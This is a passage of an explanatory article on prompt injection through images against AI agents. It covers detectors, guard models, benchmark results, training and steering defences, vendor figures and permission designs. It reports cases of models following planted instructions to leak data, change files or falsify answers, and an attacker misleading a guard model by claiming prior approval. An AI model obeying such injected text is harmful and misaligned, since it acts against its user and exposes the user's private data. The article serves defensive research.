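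Judging whether the recovered text is an attack is also difficult. When Du and colleagues gave OCR transcripts of the attack images to five existing text detectors, the best caught 29% and the others 7% or less. SnapGuard instead looks for phrases that could make an agent act, such as requests for passwords, invitations to follow a link or orders to override the task. Ordinary websites also contain requests to sign in and click on things, and SnapGuard flagged 14% of the harmless screenshots.

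Because attacks are rare, such error rates produce mostly false alarms. If a share q of images contain an attack, and the detector flags a share t of those and a share f of the rest, the share of alarms that are real is

tq / (tq + f(1 − q))

On average, SnapGuard detects 66% of attacks and wrongly flags 9% of harmless images. If one image in 1,000 contained an attack, fewer than 1% of the images it flagged would contain one. A company could send the flagged images to a slower and better detector, but could hardly block them all.

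### Using a model as the guard

A VLM can serve as that better detector. It reads the faint and tilted text that OCR misses, and it can compare the text with the user's request. Perplexity's original BrowseSafe data contained no screenshots, but *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study by Perplexity and two universities, added them. Most of its 38,675 injections come from real websites that a browsing agent visited between September 2025 and September 2026. Each attacked page is paired with an otherwise identical page without the injection, so a detector can't succeed just by recognising certain topics or layouts.

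The table shows the results for screenshots. The share of attacked pages that were flagged is calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rates, given that half of the test pages contained an attack.

| Detector | Attacked pages flagged | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 93% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | 28% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% | 34% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25% | 7% |
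| Qwen3-VL 30B | 23% | 12% |

BrowseSafe-Guard is a small model that the researchers trained to detect injections. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, which probably helped. The other detectors are general models that received only a prompt. The screenshot test did not include the largest models. On HTML, GPT-6 Astra flagged about 97% of the attacked pages and 14% of the clean ones, while Claude Opus 5.5 flagged about 80% and 4%. These rates cover all kinds of injection, so they do not measure how well the detectors find faint text.

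Even a false-alarm rate of 6% is high for an agent. If it visited 30 different harmless pages during a task and the errors were independent, it would get at least one false alarm about 85% of the time.

A guard model reads the attacker's words, so the attacker can try to mislead it too, for instance by claiming that a security team has already approved the page. The developer can limit the damage by giving the guard no tools and accepting only "safe" or "unsafe" as its output. At worst, the guard then misses an attack that would also have been missed without it.

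The *BrowseSafe++* results suggest that even a capable agent needs a separate guard, which can be a second call to the same model. In 74% of the cases in which a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged that page when its only job was to look for attacks. Claude Sonnet 5 both followed the injection and flagged the page on about 20% of the pages, and GPT-5.5 did so on about 2%.

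A model can reach the correct verdict from the wrong evidence. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Lee and Choi (2026) gave six VLMs a user's instruction and a screenshot, and asked whether any text on the page would divert an agent and, if so, for a box around that text. The box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the total area the two covered.

The researchers also made second versions of many attacked pages, replacing the hostile text with a command that fitted the user's request, in the same place and style. The last column shows how often a model that had correctly flagged the attack also classified the second version as harmless.

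| Model | Attacks detected | Detected and located | Twin called harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 72% | 64.0% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48% | 45.3% | 69.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54% | 42.6% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% | 20.1% | 46.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64% | 1.8% | 22.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40% | 4.7% | 65.5% |

Gemma 3 detected almost as many attacks as GPT-5.6 Luna but hardly ever marked the right text. It also flagged most of the harmless twins, so it seems to have been reacting to text that looked like a command. If the marked location is wrong, a program that blanks out the suspicious area before passing on the screenshot would leave the attack in place, and a person checking the alarm would look at the wrong part of the page.

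Lee and Choi partly fixed this problem by having the model transcribe the text in its own box and compare it with the words it had quoted as evidence. If they did not match, the program worked out a new box in steps. By a stricter standard of 50% overlap, this raised the share of detected attacks that Llama 4 Scout located correctly from 4% to 33%. Small differences between the scores mean little, because models wrote the benchmark's instructions and injected text, and there was little human checking of the labels.

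### Training a model to treat text in images as data

A user might ask a model for the total on an invoice that also contains an instruction to pay a different account. AI companies train models to handle such conflicts with an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions. The company's rules come first, then the application developer's, then the user's, and text from documents or websites has no authority of its own. During training, the model is given cases where instructions from these sources conflict and is rewarded for following the right one.

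Images don't fit neatly into this ranking because a picture that a user uploads is part of the user's message, but a stranger may have written the words in it. The model has to learn that the user's authority covers the request but not everything attached to it. Zhang, Baroian and colleagues found that training their models on instructions drawn as images made them more vulnerable to injections, so models that learn to work from screenshots will also need training to ignore some of the text in them.

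Adversarial training supplies such practice by showing the model attacks along with the answers it should have given. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same input x. Answer y₁ follows the user and y₂ follows the attacker. Training minimises

loss = −log σ(β [log(π(y₁|x) / π₀(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₂|x) / π₀(y₂|x))])

Here π is the probability that the model in training assigns to an answer, π₀ is the probability before training, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The loss falls as the user's answer becomes more likely relative to the attacker's. The constant β controls how far the model moves from its original behaviour.

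Activation steering works on a model while it is answering. At each layer, a model represents its input as a long list of numbers, its activations. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, recorded these while a model followed either the user or an injected instruction, and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart:

P(following the attacker) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, and the probe learns the weights w and the constant b. In most layers the probe was right almost every time, so the activations show which instruction the model is following.

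ARGUS uses this to push the activations back towards the user's side. It subtracts a multiple of w, replacing a with a − αw, which lowers the probe's score by α|w|². To reach a score of −τ, safely on the user's side, it needs

α = (w · a + b + τ) / |w|²

If the result is negative, the activations are already far enough on that side, and ARGUS does not change them. It adjusts the strength in this way because steering too strongly made the answers worse. Before steering, another probe checks whether the input contains an injection, and a final probe withholds the answer if the steering seems to have failed.

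Lu and colleagues compared this with other defences on an open model, Qwen2-VL-7B. The first column of figures gives the share of injected instructions the model carried out correctly, and the other columns give the share of users' questions it answered correctly.

| Defence | Injection carried out | User's question, image with injection | User's question, clean image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 30.9% | 49.6% |
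| General warning about prompt injection | 10.7% | 38.2% | 42.7% |
| Instruction to ignore instructions in the image | 31.5% | 24.5% | 49.4% |
| Random noise added to the image | 7.6% | 34.3% | 46.8% |
| Removing the injected text with an image editor | 0.0% | 48.5% | 49.3% |
| Adversarial training | 2.3% | 41.1% | 40.7% |
| ARGUS | 0.1% | 46.3% | 49.6% |

Adversarial training nearly stopped the attack, but it lowered the model's score on clean images by about 9 percentage points. ARGUS did not lower that score and added 3 milliseconds per image. The image editor did slightly better than ARGUS on both safety and answers to attacked images, but took 13 seconds. Telling the model to ignore the image's instructions backfired, possibly because it drew attention to them. Chen and colleagues tested warnings on newer models in *Repeat-After-Me* and found equally uneven effects.

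The test was easy in some respects. The injected text was plain black on a white strip beside the picture, and every attack in the test set was an instruction to print ten random strings. Lu and colleagues argue that an attacker without access to the model's weights would find ARGUS hard to get round. This is plausible, but the attacks they tested were not designed to get round it. Only someone who can change a model's activations can use ARGUS, so most customers of commercial models cannot.

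Training must also leave the model able to follow text in an image when the user wants it to. A person may photograph a recipe, a set of assembly instructions or a teacher's worksheet and ask the model to work through it, which a model trained never to follow text in images could not do. In principle, a model can learn both to follow such text and to ignore planted instructions, because the user's request shows which case applies. Gemini responded to this kind of permission in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

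### What the companies report

According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI trains its models against an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's internal test of instructions hidden in outside content, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would still have about a 19% chance of succeeding at least once.

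OpenAI also used a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. It contains 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were selected from earlier contests, so the test does not measure how well new attacks developed against Astra would work.

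Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model's largest gains in agent safety were in resistance to prompt injection, across coding, computer use and browser use. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, and that in a Gray Swan test the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample of those an agent meets, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could still be as high as about 2.3%.

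Results for earlier models show that the number of attempts matters. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, at least one of 100 would have succeeded about 99% of the time. Some scenarios must therefore have been much more vulnerable than others, and repeated attempts helped the attacker little in the resistant ones.

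Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 all failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a graphical interface and had to interpret the screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. Instructions in pixels could explain part of the difference, but the tasks and tools also differed.

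Safeguards outside the model can make more difference than the choice of model. In a test of its browser extension, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts per environment. The attacker's success rate against Opus 4.5 was 8.0% for the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. For Sonnet 4.5, the rates were 13.8%, 10.8% and 1.9%, so the weaker model with the improved safeguards resisted attacks much better than the stronger one without them.

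Google has published less. In a comparison from around June 2026, VentureBeat found no published injection test for the Gemini 3 models. Outside researchers have done some testing. *Repeat-After-Me* tested three commercial models and found Gemini 3.1 Pro the most vulnerable.

None of these figures measures attacks through images separately. OpenAI's section on prompt injection has no separate result for them, and the "image input" tests elsewhere in its card concern users who ask for forbidden content. Anthropic divides its injection tests into tool use, coding, computer use and browser use. A browser agent may receive a page as text, as a screenshot or as both, so a low attack success rate in browser tests could mean that the model resists instructions in images or that it rarely had to read any. Reporting results for the same attacks delivered once as text and once as images would show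 which explanation is right.

### Limiting what an agent can do

Limiting an agent's permissions works regardless of how an instruction reached the model. An agent without access to the user's mailbox cannot send the user's e-mails to a stranger, whether the text in the image was black, near-white or upside down. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its current task requires. An assistant summarising a web page needs access only to that page, but Comet's assistant could also open the user's mailbox.

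Anthropic points out that attackers can exploit a browser agent's ability to visit addresses, fill in forms, click buttons and download files. To steal information, an attacker needs the agent to read hostile content, have access to private data and be able to send data out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft, so a developer can remove the one the task needs least.

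Some tasks need all three. For example, an agent that answers e-mail must read messages from strangers, look up private details and send replies. The attacker in *VPI-Bench* who asked for one more e-mail needed only a permission the user had already granted, so permissions alone could not block that request without also blocking the user's own.

The developer can require confirmation for risky actions, a step that was missing when Trail of Bits attacked Gemini CLI. The software around the model needs to ask the user for this confirmation and show exactly what will happen, such as the recipient and full text of a message. If the model decides when to ask or writes the explanation, an instruction in an image could lead it to skip the question or describe the action as routine.

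OpenAI gives its models a written policy on when to ask. In simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, the policy reduced unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for GPT-6 Astra. It did not reduce data leaks by Astra, which were 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. The tests covered mistakes and overreach, not prompt injection, and the policy works only if the model follows it.

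Each confirmation also makes an agent less useful. A person who has to approve 30 steps might as well do the task themselves, and after the first dozen may approve the rest without reading them. Asking only about payments, messages, deletions and permission changes reduces the number of confirmations, but the developer has to predict which actions are dangerous. That is difficult because a dangerous action, such as adding a login page to a website, can look like an ordinary file change.

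A stricter design separates control from data by splitting the agent into two models. The first sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan. The second reads the untrusted image, has no tools, and can return only a particular kind of value. For an invoice, the plan might be to read the amount and account number, compare the account with the supplier's saved details, ask the user and then pay. Hidden text could make the second model return the wrong amount, but could not add a step that sends an e-mail, because the model's output cannot change the plan. CaMeL, a 2025 design, works this way.

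This suits tasks whose steps are known beforehand. An agent that operates a computer from screenshots often has to look at the screen to decide what to do next, so the untrusted screenshot influences its actions. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues exploited this with pop-ups disguised as steps in the user's task. A developer can still limit which sites the agent may visit and what it may submit there.

NVIDIA adds monitoring, limits on how fast an agent can act, and the ability to roll back changes. Version control makes it easy to undo edits to code, and a bank may be able to hold a payment for a day, but an e-mail can't be taken back once someone has read it.

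Even an agent with no tools can give a false answer. In *BrowseSafe++*, an automated attacker revised its injection after each failure, making up to 64 attempts per task. Some attacks aimed only to change what the agent told the user, and others to change something in its environment, such as a file or a message.

| Model | Changed the answer | Changed the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40.6% | 7.9% |
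| GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.9% | 83.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 97.0% | 91.4% |

The original injections had succeeded on only 0.5% to 4.0% of the tasks, so the search accounts for most of these rates. Removing the tools that change things would reduce the right-hand column to zero and leave the other column unchanged. A false answer can do harm when it ranks one seller above another, recommends a job applicant or leaves a warning out of a medical summary. Links to the original passages let the user check an answer, but many people use a summary because they don't have time to read the original.

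### Making the model's eyesight worse

Some of these results suggest a cruder defence. The model may not need to read text that a person could not have read, so the developer could blur images, shrink them or turn every near-white pixel white. Random noise worked fairly well in the *ARGUS* experiment, and halving the resolution almost stopped the attack on GPT-5.5 in *Repeat-After-Me*.

A model limited to text that a healthy eye can read comfortably would be of little help to the people who most need it to read faint text, because they cannot read it themselves. Someone with low vision may use a model to read a medicine leaflet or the pale grey print on a bill. A historian may have only a poor scan of a faded letter, and a claimant only a worn receipt. Specialised transcription models already score badly on old scans, so there is little room to reduce this ability further.

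Blurring also does nothing against large, plain text that no person looks at, such as the instructions in Ghostcommit's image. A model doesn't have to read badly to be safe. The small models in Cheng and colleagues' experiment could read instructions that they seldom followed, so developers can try to make a model less likely to follow instructions in images without making it worse at reading them.

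One compromise is to vary image quality with the image's source and the agent's powers. The model could receive a user's scan for transcription at full resolution but with no tools, while an agent that can spend money would receive strangers' pictures at a lower resolution. This still would not serve a blind person who wants an agent to buy groceries and check the ingredients in a photograph of the packet.
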